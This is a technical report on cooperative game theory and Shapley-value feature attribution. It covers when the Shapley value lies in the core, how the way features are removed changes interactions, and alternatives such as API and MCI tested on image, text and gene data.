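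The Shapley value, which averages over all orders, can be in the core even when the game is not convex. In the three-player family, it gives each player w/3 and each pair 2w/3, which is at least 1 when w is 1.5 or more, so the games with w between 1.5 and 2 are examples. Abe and Nakada cite average convexity, a condition weaker than convexity that is also sufficient to put the Shapley value in the core. They also give their own exact condition, which describes the games whose Shapley value is in the core as combinations of simpler games.

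### The glove game

In the three-player family, the Shapley value is in the core whenever the core is not empty, because the players are interchangeable. This is not true of all games. Suppose player 1 owns a left glove and players 2 and 3 each own a right glove. A pair sells for 1 and a single glove for nothing. The coalitions {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3} are worth 1 and all others are worth 0, as in the six-seat parliament, so the Shapley value is again (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

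The core consists of the single division (1, 0, 0). Players 1 and 2 must receive at least 1 between them, and the total is 1, so nothing remains for player 3. The same reasoning with players 1 and 3 leaves nothing for player 2. Under the Shapley value, players 1 and 2 together receive 5/6, although they could sell their gloves for 1 without player 3.

The core reflects competition between the two right gloves. If player 2 asks for any positive amount, player 1 can buy from player 3 for slightly less, so the price falls to zero. The lecture notes *Coalitional games* introduce the Shapley value with a voting game that has the same worths, and point out that we wouldn't expect player 1 to get everything, since player 1 alone is worth nothing.

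The game is superadditive but not convex. The interaction between the two right gloves is −1 when the left glove is present, because either one completes the pair and the other then adds nothing. A model has the same game if it outputs 1 when feature 1 and at least one of features 2 and 3 are present. The core would give the duplicate features 2 and 3 a share of 0 each, although the output would be 0 if both were absent.

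In another example from *Coalitional games*, the core is larger, but the Shapley value is still outside it. A farmer's land is worth $1 million to her, $2 million to an industrialist and $3 million to a developer. In the core, the industrialist gets nothing, the farmer gets between $2 million and $3 million, and the developer gets the rest of the $3 million, as one would expect if the land went to the highest bidder for at least the second-highest bid. The Shapley value gives the industrialist about $167,000, so the farmer and the developer would do better by dealing without him.

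Elkind and colleagues prove that a simple game, such as the glove game, has a non-empty core only if some player belongs to every winning coalition, and that the core gives everything to such players. The Shapley value, however, gives a positive share to every player who ever turns a losing coalition into a winning one. It therefore lies in the core only if the players who do this all belong to every winning coalition, which means that the game is an AND of some of its players.

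Chang and colleagues write that the Shapley value lies at the center of the core "when the core exists". Shapley's 1971 paper, which they cite, proves this only for convex games, and the glove game is a counterexample to the general claim. Their theorem about convexity and interactions does not depend on that claim.

### Adding a fixed amount for each player

Suppose each player i adds an extra amount c_i to the worth of any coalition it joins, regardless of the other members. A coalition's worth then rises by the sum of its members' amounts. For a model with binary features and an all-zero baseline, adding a term c_i × x_i to the output for each feature has this effect.

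Adding a fixed amount c_i to the worth of every coalition that contains player i raises each of i's marginal contributions by c_i, so large enough amounts make any game monotone. In the XOR game, for example, each single feature has worth 1 and the pair has worth 0. With an extra 1 for each feature, all three coalitions have worth 2, and including a second feature no longer lowers the worth.

The new game is still not superadditive, since the features' separate values total 4 but they are worth only 2 together. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that adding a fixed amount for each player never changes whether a game is superadditive. For any two disjoint coalitions, each member's added amount appears once on each side of the inequality and cancels. The added amounts also cancel in every pairwise interaction, which remains −2 in the modified XOR, so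 convexity doesn't change either.

Adding c_i to each player's share turns any division in the old core into one in the new core. The Shapley value shifts by the same amounts, so it is in the new core exactly when it was in the old one. An analyst can therefore make a game monotone without changing any coalition's incentive to leave. Superadditivity and convexity depend only on what changes when features are combined, whereas monotonicity also depends on what each feature does alone. Monotonicity can therefore hold when two features are complete duplicates, as in OR, and fail when they don't interact at all, as in the model where feature 2 lowers the output.

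## Do the features of a trained model cooperate?

The features of a trained model do not choose whether to join a coalition. The model requires a complete input every time it runs, so the grand coalition forms by construction, and smaller coalitions exist only because an analyst fills in the missing values. The assumption that the grand coalition will form is therefore trivially true of features. It is informative only as a claim that the coalitions' worths follow the pattern that would lead players with a choice to join.

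The merging argument justifies that pattern for people, because two groups that merge can carry on as before and add up their earnings. A model can't do this, because when it receives the features in S and T together, it runs once and returns one output, not the sum of its outputs on S and on T. In OR, the two features together raise the output no more than either does alone, but the superadditive cover, which repaired the farmers' game, would give the pair a worth of 2. The shares would then add up to an output that the model never produces.

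An analyst therefore has to check superadditivity for each game. The Shapley value is still unique when superadditivity fails. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states this uniqueness for every real-valued characteristic function with v(∅) = 0. In the proof, each game is a weighted sum of AND-like games, one per coalition, which are worth 1 when all members of that coalition are present and 0 otherwise. Efficiency, symmetry and dummy determine the shares in these AND-like games, and linearity extends them to the weighted sum, even when some weights are negative.

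### Explaining a prediction

Consider a classifier that outputs a probability for each of several classes. Let p_k(S) be the probability of class k when only the features in S are present, and let v_k(S) = p_k(S) − p_k(∅) be the game for that class. For every coalition S, the probabilities add up to one however the analyst fills in the absent features, because an average of several sets of probabilities also adds up to one. Summing v_k(S) over all classes therefore gives 1 − 1 = 0.

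The next step is a derivation made here, not a published result. For two disjoint coalitions S and T, the gain from merging in class k is

g_k = v_k(S ∪ T) − v_k(S) − v_k(T).

Each of the three terms sums to zero over the classes, so the gains do too. If every class game is superadditive, no gain is negative, and since the gains sum to zero, they must all be zero. All the class games can therefore be superadditive only if they are all additive, meaning that every coalition is worth the sum of what its members are worth alone. By the same reasoning, they can all be monotone only if no feature ever changes any probability.

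Whether features cooperate depends on which class the analyst explains, because with two classes, the game for one is the game for the other with its signs reversed. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants only if their income and credit history are both good, an AND. In the game for approval, each feature alone is worth 0 and the pair is worth 1, so the game is superadditive. In the game for rejection, each feature alone is still worth 0 but the pair is worth −1, so superadditivity fails for the same model and the same applicant. With OR and XOR, superadditivity holds only in the game for the output 0, which here means rejection.

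The derivation doesn't apply to the raw scores that many classifiers compute before converting them to probabilities, because those scores need not have a constant sum. The choice of scale can also create or remove cooperation. Suppose each of two features adds 2 to the log-odds of approval, which start at −4. On the log-odds scale, the game is additive. On the probability scale, one feature raises the probability of approval from 0.02 to 0.12 and both raise it to 0.50, so the pair is worth 0.48 and each feature alone only 0.10. If the log-odds started at 0, the pair would be worth less on the probability scale than the sum of the two features' separate values.

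### Explaining accuracy

Some methods divide a model's accuracy on a dataset among its features, instead of dividing a single prediction. The worth of a coalition is then the amount by which its features reduce the error. Larger coalitions tend to be worth more in such a game, because a learner can ignore information that doesn't help.

Tripathi, Hemachandra and Trivedi (2020), in *Interpretable feature subset selection*, train a separate linear classifier for each coalition. They measure error by the hinge loss, which penalises examples that the classifier gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin. The worth v(S) of a coalition S is the training error with no features minus the training error with the features in S.

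This game is always monotone. If T contains S, a classifier with access to T can reproduce any classifier on S by giving the extra features a weight of 0. Training selects the classifier with the lowest error, and the best of a larger set can't be worse than the best of a smaller one. Part of the merging argument therefore holds, since the larger coalition can use the classifier of either part. But it can use only one classifier at a time, so it can't add the two error reductions together. Because the error can't fall below zero, superadditivity must fail whenever two features each remove more than half of the error.

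The grand coalition assumption fails on the Titanic dataset, which has three features and 2,201 examples. Feature 2 alone is worth 0.0056, feature 3 alone is worth 0.1977, and the two together are also worth 0.1977. The Shapley values calculated from the published worths are about 0.003 for feature 2 and 0.195 for feature 3, so both features receive less than they are worth alone. Tripathi and colleagues list the core of this game as non-empty, but by their own numbers it is empty, because the two features would have to receive at least 0.2033 between them and the grand coalition is worth only 0.1977.

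Only one of the 14 datasets in the comparison gives a convex game, and it has just three features. Each of the other 13 games therefore contains at least one negative interaction.

The monotonicity proof depends on the classifier being able to switch off an added feature and so do no worse than before. A kernel classifier compares examples by a similarity computed from all the features, so it has no separate weight for each feature that it could set to 0. When Tripathi and colleagues used kernels together with a penalty on large weights, most worths became negative, monotonicity failed, and the set of important features varied between trials. They concluded that the grand coalition would not form, and so the Shapley value was unjustified. Their argument relies too much on monotonicity, because players can be better off apart even in a monotone game, like the farmers'.

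The proof also covers only training error. On new examples, a feature that helped the classifier fit noise can increase the error. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2026) mentions removing features with "harmful contributions" as one use of Shapley values.

In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) keep a single trained model and average its output over the absent features, conditional on the present ones. Their method, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), defines a coalition's worth as the reduction in expected loss compared with always giving the average prediction. They expect larger coalitions to be worth more in general, but guarantee it only for an optimal model.

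An optimal classifier outputs the true probability of each class given the input. Averaging its output over the absent features gives the true probability given the present ones. If the loss is cross-entropy, which penalises low probabilities for the correct class, the worth of S is the mutual information I(Y; X_S), the amount by which the features in S reduce uncertainty about the label Y. Feature i's marginal contribution is the further reduction I(Y; X_i | X_S), which is never negative because extra information can't increase uncertainty on average. The game is therefore monotone, and no SAGE value is negative.

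A poor model has no such guarantee. Suppose the label is a fair coin toss and the model assigns 90% to heads or to tails depending on a feature that is a second, unrelated coin toss. Without the feature, the average prediction is 50% and the loss is 1 bit. With it, the loss is 1.74 bits, so the feature's worth is −0.74 bits.

Monotonicity still doesn't establish that merging pays. One can write feature i's contribution as

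I(Y; X_i | X_S) = H(X_i | X_S) − H(X_i | X_S, Y),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about feature i. If the features are independent of one another, the first term is the same for every S, and the second can only shrink as S grows. Contributions then never shrink, so the game is convex. If the features are instead independent once the label is known, like several noisy measurements of the same quantity, the second term is constant and the first can only shrink. Contributions then never grow, and merging never pays.

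Explaining accuracy rather than a prediction can therefore reverse the sign of an interaction. The table gives the interaction I_12(∅) for AND, OR and XOR. The first two columns are for the prediction at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), and the last is for the accuracy of an optimal model when the two features are independent fair coin tosses.

| Model | Explaining output 1 | Explaining output 0 | Explaining accuracy, in bits |
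|---|---|---|---|
| AND | +1 | −1 | +0.19 |
| OR | −1 | +1 | +0.19 |
| XOR | −2 | +2 | +1 |

In XOR, neither feature alone gives any information about the output, but together they determine it. This makes them complements for predicting the output, although each cancels the other's effect at the input (1, 1).

### Duplicate features

Convexity in the accuracy game relied on independent features, and exact copies are as far from independent as features can be. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, add a feature C that always equals an existing feature B. Under conditional completion, knowing B, knowing C and knowing both amount to the same thing, so

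v({B}) = v({C}) = v({B,C}).

If this worth is positive, the separate worths of the two copies add up to twice their joint worth, so superadditivity fails. The equality also holds for mutual information and for the unpenalised linear classifiers of Tripathi and colleagues. Both games remain monotone, because adding a second copy does not lower the worth.

The copy also changes the share of the other feature, A. Suppose A and B are each worth 6 alone and 9 together, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5. Once C counts as a separate player, A gets 4, while B and its copy C get 2.5 each. The model's predictions on real data haven't changed, but 0.5 has moved from A to the two copies. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different numbers, depending on whether they include a harmless-looking feature that is perfectly correlated with a sensitive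 one.

Under baseline completion, the result depends on how the model uses the copies. If it takes their average, each copy is worth half as much as the pair. If it uses only B, C is worth nothing. In both cases the pair is worth the sum of the two copies' values, so superadditivity holds for the copies. But to evaluate B without C, the analyst has to run the model on an input where the copies disagree, which never happens in the data.

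### How the removal method changes the game

The sign of an interaction can depend on how the analyst removes features, even when the model, input and class are fixed. Merrick and Taly compare four Shapley-based methods on their toy hiring system, which recommends only men who lift well. The table shows each method's attributions for such a man and the interaction implied by its definition of worth.

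| Method and source of the missing values | Being male | Lifting | Total | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP: applicants who match on the present features | 0.028 | 0.472 | 0.50 | −0.056 |
| KernelSHAP: all applicants | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| QII: each feature drawn separately from all applicants | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| IME: all possible inputs, equally weighted | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 | +0.25 |

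The model is an AND, and three of the methods give a superadditive game, but SHAP, as defined with conditional completion, does not. All the good lifters in the data are men, so lifting alone determines the recommendation and is worth 0.5, as much as the pair. Being male is worth 0.056 on its own, so the two separate values add up to 0.556, more than the pair is worth.

Correlated data can produce interactions even in a linear model, as Fumagalli and colleagues show for two normally distributed features. One example is a model that adds two such features, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose correlation is 0.5. If both features are 1 above average in the input, each alone is worth 1.5 under conditional completion, because a high value of one raises the expected value of the other. The pair is worth 2, so the interaction is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1. If both features are 1 below average, the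 interaction is +1. Under marginal or baseline completion, the interaction is 0 for every input.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a more extreme case with a linear model of diabetes progression, which was trained on ten measurements per patient but uses only three. Baseline completion gave the other seven an attribution of zero, but conditional completion from the rows of the training data did not.

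If a patient shares no exact value with any other patient, fixing any one measurement leaves only that patient's row. Every non-empty coalition has the same worth, the patient's prediction minus the average prediction. The ten measurements behave like copies of one feature, so each gets a tenth of the total, whether or not the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. They argue that the uniqueness of the Shapley value means little when one model can produce so many different games.

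### Counting negative interactions

How often interactions in a neural network are negative also depends on the choice of class and removal method. In a two-class model explained on the probability scale, every positive interaction for one class is a negative interaction of the same size for the other. Exactly half of the non-zero interactions across both classes are therefore negative, whatever the network has learned. A count can be informative only for a stated class, such as the one the model predicts.

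Averaging can also hide negative interactions. Pelegrina and colleagues use the Shapley interaction index, which averages a pair's interaction over the coalitions of other players, and they read a negative average as redundancy. In the three-player majority vote, a pair's interaction is +1 without the third player and −1 with it. These average to 0, which they would read as independence on average, but the −1 means the game isn't convex. Counting pairs with a negative index can therefore miss interactions that break convexity.

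The importance of interactions among larger groups is also uncertain. Pelegrina and colleagues cite *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) as evidence that such interactions barely exist in explanations of single predictions. But Bordt and von Luxburg illustrate their method with a random forest that predicts income, and they describe this forest as relying on very high degrees of interaction.

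### Does the game match the user's question?

Kumar and colleagues argue more broadly that the game doesn't correspond to what people want from an explanation. This objection would remain even if everyone agreed on how to remove features.

Shapley values can mislead people who want to know how to get a better result. Suppose a model scores applicants by f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average score is 0, and an applicant with x = 1 scores 2, so the Shapley value of x is +2. Raising x would lower this applicant's score, which is already the maximum, though the positive value might suggest that a higher x would help. A failure of cooperation can't be the cause, because the game has only one player.

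Their second example multiplies independent features that each average zero. If any feature is absent, the expected product is zero, so only the grand coalition has any worth and all features get equal shares. For the values 0.1 and 60, the output is 6 and each feature gets 3. This game is convex, so its Shapley value is in the core, but the shares don't reflect the sizes of the values. If one of the two values were negative, the output would be negative too, and the game would no longer be superadditive. The cooperation conditions can therefore hold for one input and fail for another, even though the attribution is equally uninformative for both.

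Other people want to know the cause of an outcome. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings if it has either of two mutations and the temperature is right. Lipton argues that people prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. For a beetle with both mutations, this is the glove game, with the temperature as the left glove. The core matches Lipton's view by giving the temperature all the credit, whereas the Shapley value gives a third of it to the mutations.

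People also use attributions to judge whether a model is acceptable. Kumar and colleagues cite Kaur and colleagues (2020), who found that many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. They also cite Weerts and colleagues (2019), who found no evidence that SHAP helped users assess whether predictions were correct.

Merrick and Taly had already proposed that the Shapley value could explain why a model gave one output rather than the output for a chosen reference. Kumar and colleagues accept that reading but find it incomplete. Someone has to choose the reference, and the calculation still relies on unrealistic mixtures of the input and the reference. A feature's share also averages its effect over many such mixtures, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing that feature alone.

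Bordt and von Luxburg offer a more precise defence for models that are a sum of functions of single features. For these models, Shapley values under marginal completion recover each feature's own term exactly, apart from a constant, even when the features are correlated. For models with interactions, they add separate terms for groups of features. Kumar and colleagues also grant that the Shapley value matches common intuition for linear models with independent features. In an additive model explained with marginal completion, a feature contributes the same amount to every coalition, so its share would be the same whether or not the grand coalition formed.

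## What happens to Shapley attributions when features overlap?

If two features provide the same information, each contributes less when the other is present, and the Shapley value averages a feature's contributions with and without the other. Chang and colleagues argue that this average can be too low, so that a feature with a strong effect ranks below one with a weaker effect. They blame the efficiency axiom and propose a rule without it.

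### Solo effect plus interactions

The argument starts by rewriting the Shapley value. Suppose the players enter a room in random order, and players j, k and l enter in that order, followed by i. In an empty room, i would have added v({i}). The presence of j changes this amount by the interaction I_ij(∅), k changes it by a further I_ik({j}), and l by a further I_il({j,k}). Player i's marginal contribution is therefore its value alone plus one interaction for each player who came earlier.

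To get the Shapley value, we average over all n! orders. The solo worth appears in every order. The interaction I_ij(T) appears only when the members of T come first, j comes next and i comes at some later point. This happens in |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! orders, so

φ_i(v) = v({i}) + Σ_j Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × I_ij(T),

where j runs over the other players and T over the coalitions that contain neither i nor j.

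With two players, the formula is φ_1 = v({1}) + ½ I_12(∅). The interaction term lowers each feature's attribution from its solo worth of 1 to ½ in OR, and raises it from 0 to ½ in AND. With more players, the weights for any one partner j still add up to ½, and small coalitions T get most of that weight.

All the weights are positive, so every negative interaction lowers the shares of both players involved. In the glove game, the owner of a right glove is worth nothing alone. The interaction with the left glove adds 1 × ⅓, and the interaction with the other right glove, once the left one is present, subtracts 1 × ⅙. The owner's share is therefore ⅙, but it would be ½ without the other right glove.

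A game with negative interactions is never convex. Chang and colleagues argue that in such a game, efficiency requires the shares to add up to the grand coalition's total, even though rational players might not have agreed to produce it.

### Redundancy and saturation

Their main example has eight features, each either present (1) or absent (0):

f = max(x1, x2, x3, 4x4) + max(6x5, 6x6, 6x7, 7x8).

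In Chang and colleagues' slides, the two maxima represent max pooling, a step in many image classifiers that keeps only the largest value in each small region. With all features present, the output is 4 + 7 = 11. Feature 8 supplies the 7, but its Shapley value is 10/4, lower than feature 4's 13/4.

The two groups don't affect each other, so feature 8's contribution depends only on features 5, 6 and 7. In a quarter of the orders, it comes before all three and adds 7. In the rest, the group already supplies 6 and feature 8 adds 1, so its average is (7 + 3 × 1)/4 = 10/4. Feature 4 adds 4 when it comes first in its group and 3 otherwise, so its average is (4 + 3 × 3)/4 = 13/4. Feature 8 loses more because its substitutes are nearly as good. The interaction between features 8 and 5 is −6, compared with −1 between features 4 and 1.

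A second example shows the effect of saturation. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and it is almost flat when z is large. The model is

f = 10σ(7x1 + 6x2) + 10σ(2x3 + 0.1x4).

Feature 1 alone raises the output by 4.99 and feature 2 alone by 4.98, but together they raise it by only 5.00, because the first sigmoid has reached its ceiling. Their interaction is therefore almost −5, and feature 1's Shapley value is 2.51. Feature 3 alone raises the output by 3.81, less than feature 1 does, but its partner's effect is too small to replace its own, so its Shapley value is 3.73 and it ranks above feature 1.

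The result depends on the scale, as it does with log-odds and probabilities. A game built on the sum inside the first sigmoid would be additive, and features 1 and 2 would receive shares of 7 and 6.

Chang and colleagues expect the same problems in deep networks, since convolutional networks use max pooling and transformers use the softmax, which saturates like the sigmoid. This is plausible, but max pooling or a softmax alone doesn't determine the sign of an interaction. If a later layer multiplies the pooled value by −1, an interaction of −6 becomes +6.

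### Aggregated Positive Interactions

The proposed remedy, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), uses the same formula but replaces each negative interaction with zero:

API_i(v) = v({i}) + Σ_j Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × max(I_ij(T), 0).

In a convex game there is nothing to replace, so API equals the Shapley value. In any other game, no feature gets less than its Shapley value and at least two get more, so the scores add up to more than v(N). In the first example, API gives 7 to feature 8 and 4 to feature 4. In the second, it gives 4.99 to feature 1 and 3.81 to feature 3. Both rankings now match what Chang and colleagues expected.

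Proponents of API accept the loss of efficiency because, with a fixed total, giving more to some features means giving less to others. They also note that a Shapley value can be zero because positive and negative contributions cancel, as in XOR. They claim that in 0-normalized games, where no player is worth anything alone, a zero under API means that the feature cannot raise the output.

The interactions take a lot of computation, because there is one for every pair of features and every coalition of the others. Chang and colleagues therefore sample random orders and use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each feature. Starting from the baseline, their algorithm switches on one feature at a time and recomputes all the gradients in a single backward pass through the network. If switching on feature j changes the gradient for feature i, the algorithm approximates their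 interaction by multiplying this change by the difference between i's actual and baseline values. It keeps the positive results and averages over the sampled orders.

### Tests on images and text

Chang and colleagues tested API on VGG19 and ResNet50, two image classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They divided each image into a 20 × 20 grid, treated the 400 patches as players, and sampled 100 orders. For comparison, they approximated the Shapley value by adding up all the sampled interactions, including negative ones.

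On VGG19, the approximate Shapley values were spread over much of the image. API's attributions were concentrated on the eyes, nose and front paws of a red panda, and on the wheels and windows of a sports car. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to max pooling, which keeps only the largest value from neighbouring patches.

On ResNet50, Chang and colleagues added two established methods. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, here 40,000. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, here in 100 steps. Insertion measured the model's score for the class with only the top 30% of patches present, and Deletion measured the score after removing the bottom 30%. API scored better overall, although KernelSHAP sometimes did better. Chang and colleagues suggest that the gradient approximation may explain those cases.

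Both measures reward a method for finding patches that are enough to produce a high score. Neither involves removing the top patches, which would show how much the model depends on them. A feature with many substitutes does well when the test is whether it is enough and badly when the test is to remove it, so the choice of measures favours API.

The approximation error can also be large. In the sigmoid example, the true interaction between features 1 and 2 is about −5, but the gradient method gives about −17 by this report's calculation. Feature 1's approximate Shapley value would then be −3.67 instead of 2.51. API is unaffected in this case because it discards the interaction. If the approximate Shapley values in the image tests relied on the same gradients, some of their scatter may come from the approximation.

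Another test added patches in order of their scores until the predicted class probabilities almost matched those for the full image (a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.001). The table shows the average number of patches needed.

| Method | Patches needed, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| API | 203 |
| KernelSHAP | 272 |
| Approximate Shapley value | 282 |
| Integrated Gradients | 343 |

API needed patches covering about half the image, 25% fewer than KernelSHAP, the next-best method. Every ten orders took around 55 seconds, and the results were stable after 30, so each image took about three minutes on one graphics card.

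The language test used BERT, a transformer, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 300 sampled orders. Among the top 20% of words in a negative review, the approximate Shapley value highlighted only "hardly be", while API highlighted "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". In a positive review, API highlighted "i really liked this movie", while the approximate Shapley value gave low scores to several of those words. The longer phrases make more sense to a reader, but that doesn't show BERT relied on them, because a model can reach the right answer from fewer words than a person would quote.

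### Checking the remedy

The calculations in this part are original to this report. In the max example, every interaction is zero or negative, so API gives each feature its solo worth. The eight scores are 1, 1, 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 7, which add up to 32, although the output is 11. API also gives each feature its solo worth in the sigmoid example, so in both cases it amounts to scoring each feature with the others switched off.

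The next check is to explain a class and its opposite. The table gives each feature's score in AND, OR and XOR, for the input (1, 1) and the all-zero baseline.

| Model | Shapley, output 1 | Shapley, output 0 | API, output 1 | API, output 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ½ | −½ | ½ | 0 |
| OR | ½ | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley values for output 0 are the negatives of those for output 1, as they should be, but the API scores are not. In OR, API gives each feature 1 as a reason for output 1 but only −½ as a reason against output 0. In AND, the two features together reduce the probability of output 0 from 1 to 0, but API attributes none of this reduction to either feature.

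A feature's API scores for the two classes don't mirror each other if the feature has any interactions. Switching classes reverses the game, which turns the feature's negative interactions into positive ones, so API discards one set for the first class and the other set for the second. The two scores add up to the weighted size of all the feature's interactions, and they would have to add up to zero to mirror each other.

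XOR also shows why the claim about zero scores needs its restriction. In the game for output 0, each feature gets an API score of zero, even though adding it when the other feature is present raises the output by 1.

The same behaviour occurs in a trained model. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues trained a small decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. The tree's average prediction is 0.24. For one observation, knowing only the light level raises this to 0.40, and knowing only the hour raises it to 0.25. Knowing both lowers it to 0.01, so the interaction between the two features is −0.40.

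The Shapley values are −0.04 for light and −0.19 for the hour, which add up to the fall of 0.23. API drops the interaction and gives +0.16 and +0.01, both positive, although the tree is now almost certain that the room is empty. For the class "empty", the interaction is +0.40, and API and the Shapley value both give 0.04 for light and 0.19 for the hour. Chang and colleagues advise caution in regression, where a fall in the output can be meaningful, and this example suggests that classification needs the same care.

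Efficiency also probably does not cause the rankings they object to. If we scale the API scores in the max example down to a total of 11, efficiency holds and feature 8 still ranks first. It gets 2.41, slightly less than its Shapley value of 2.5, and feature 4 gets 1.38. The order depends on how a rule weights the contributions, and scaling the scores to the required total afterwards does not change it.

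*ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) studies prediction games in which some features raise the output and others lower it. It shows that the simplest efficient rule, which divides the total in proportion to solo worths, can fail badly in such games. If v({1}) = −3, v({2}) = 2 and v({1,2}) = 1, the rule gives 3 to feature 1, which lowers the output, and −2 to feature 2, which raises it. The Shapley values are −2 for feature 1 and 3 for feature 2.

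Their own rule, ESENSC, starts with the average of what a feature adds alone and what it adds after all the others. It then spreads any difference from the required total equally over the features for which at least one of these two amounts is not zero. In the max example, feature 8 gets 3.125, feature 4 gets 2.625, and all the attributions sum to exactly 11. But features 1, 2 and 3 each get −0.375, although none of them ever lowers the output. Hiraki and colleagues designed the rule as a substitute for the Shapley value that takes less computation. The two match exactly if no group of three or more features has a joint effect of its own.

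API lacks linearity as well as efficiency, as the table for AND, OR and XOR implies. Without linearity, an analyst can't get a random forest's attributions by computing API for each tree and averaging the results. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) drop the same two axioms in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* to rank features better.

API also corrects the Shapley value in some games where the players have good reason to form the grand coalition and accept its division. Suppose three players are worth 0 alone, 1 in pairs and 1.8 all together. This game isn't convex, but the Shapley value of 0.6 each is in the core, so no group could do better by leaving. API still raises each share to ⅔, for a total of 2.

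### Does a replaceable feature deserve a small share?

Whether 10/4 is too little for feature 8 depends on what the user wants to know. The table compares features 4 and 8 in the max example.

| Measure | Feature 4 | Feature 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in output when added alone | 4 | 7 |
| Fall in output when removed from the complete input | 3 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| API | 4 | 7 |

Feature 8 can produce the most by itself, but the model can least do without feature 4. If feature 8 is removed, any of its neighbours supplies 6, and the output falls only from 11 to 10. The Shapley value counts what a feature adds by itself, what it adds to the full set, and everything in between, so there is a reason for it to rank feature 4 first.

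The group totals also look sensible. Features 1 to 4 together get 4 and features 5 to 8 get 7, exactly what each group adds to the output. The second group matters more, but its four members are almost interchangeable and share the credit. An analyst who treated each region of the image as one player would get these totals directly.

*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) describes two users who want different answers. An engineer wants to understand a particular model, so if two genes carry the same information and the model uses only one, the engineer wants to see that one. A scientist trains a model to learn about a disease. To the scientist, both genes are equally important, and neither should lose importance because someone also measured the other.

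The Shapley value can mislead a scientist when features overlap, as an example with three independent yes-or-no features shows. The outcome is positive if feature 1 is present along with at least one of features 2 and 3, and a coalition's worth is the information it gives about the outcome. The Shapley values are 0.65 for feature 1 and 0.15 for each of the others. Adding three exact copies of feature 1 lowers its score to 0.15 and raises the scores of features 2 and 3 to 0.18 each, which makes them rank as the most important.

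The four copies still get about 0.60 between them, so most of the credit stays with the same information, but the ranking of individual features no longer shows this. A scientist who measures many proteins related to a suspected biological mechanism would make each protein look less important.

Their alternative, Marginal Contribution Feature Importance (MCI), takes a feature's largest marginal contribution instead of the average:

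MCI_i(v) = max over S of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Three axioms define the score. A feature's score must be at least as large as the value the full feature set would lose without it. Removing other features must never raise its score. The score must be the smallest that satisfies these two conditions.

Only MCI satisfies all three axioms. Let S be the coalition to which feature i contributes most. The first axiom requires i's score in the smaller game containing only i and the features in S to be at least its contribution to S. The second requires its score in the full game to be at least as high as in the smaller one. The third rules out any score higher than that contribution.

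An exact copy creates no new opportunities to contribute, so MCI doesn't change when features are duplicated. In the example above, we calculate that MCI gives 0.75 to feature 1 and 0.25 to each of the others, with or without the copies. API lacks this property. In AND, it gives each feature ½, but duplicating feature 2 produces the glove game and lowers that feature's API score to ⅓. MCI gives 1 to every feature in both games.

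Catav and colleagues tested MCI on data for 50 genes from 571 breast cancer patients, where the task was to identify which of four types of the disease each patient had. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how well it placed genes with a known link to breast cancer near the top. They also made three copies of the top gene and measured how much the ranking changed, where 0 means no change.

| Method | Quality of top 3 | Quality of top 20 | Change in top 3 after copying |
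|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Shapley value | 0.77 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Solo worth | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Loss when removed from the full set | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

MCI did better than the Shapley value at the top of the list, but so did solo worth, which is much easier to compute. Catav and colleagues conclude that the genes have no strong synergies in this dataset. The test therefore confirms that the Shapley value is sensitive to overlap, but gives little evidence that MCI is worth the extra computation. MCI should have the advantage in cases like XOR, where neither feature gives any information alone.

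MCI also assumes that the game is monotone, which is reasonable for the accuracy of a well-trained model but not for a single prediction. A feature that only lowers a prediction would get a score of 0, the same as a feature the model ignores. And because MCI keeps only each feature's largest marginal contribution, its scores can add up to far more than v(N), as API's do, and in the max example they add up to 32.

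### Measuring what the scores leave out

An analyst can keep the Shapley value and also report how much it leaves out. Kumar and colleagues propose Shapley residuals, which measure this for each feature. They represent the coalitions as corners of a cube, with an edge between any two coalitions that differ by one player. Each edge is labeled with that player's marginal contribution.

For player i, they keep the numbers on i's own edges and set all the others to zero. If i contributes the same amount to every coalition, there is a game whose marginal contributions match these numbers exactly. Otherwise, they find the game with the smallest sum of squared differences from these numbers. The worth of the grand coalition in this closest game is i's Shapley value, and the remaining differences on the edges are i's residual.

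With two players, the length of the residual (the square root of its summed squares) is half the size of their interaction, by our calculation. The length is ½ for AND, ½ for OR and 1 for XOR. A large residual is therefore a sign that a feature's share depends on other features, but its length doesn't show whether the features help or replace one another.

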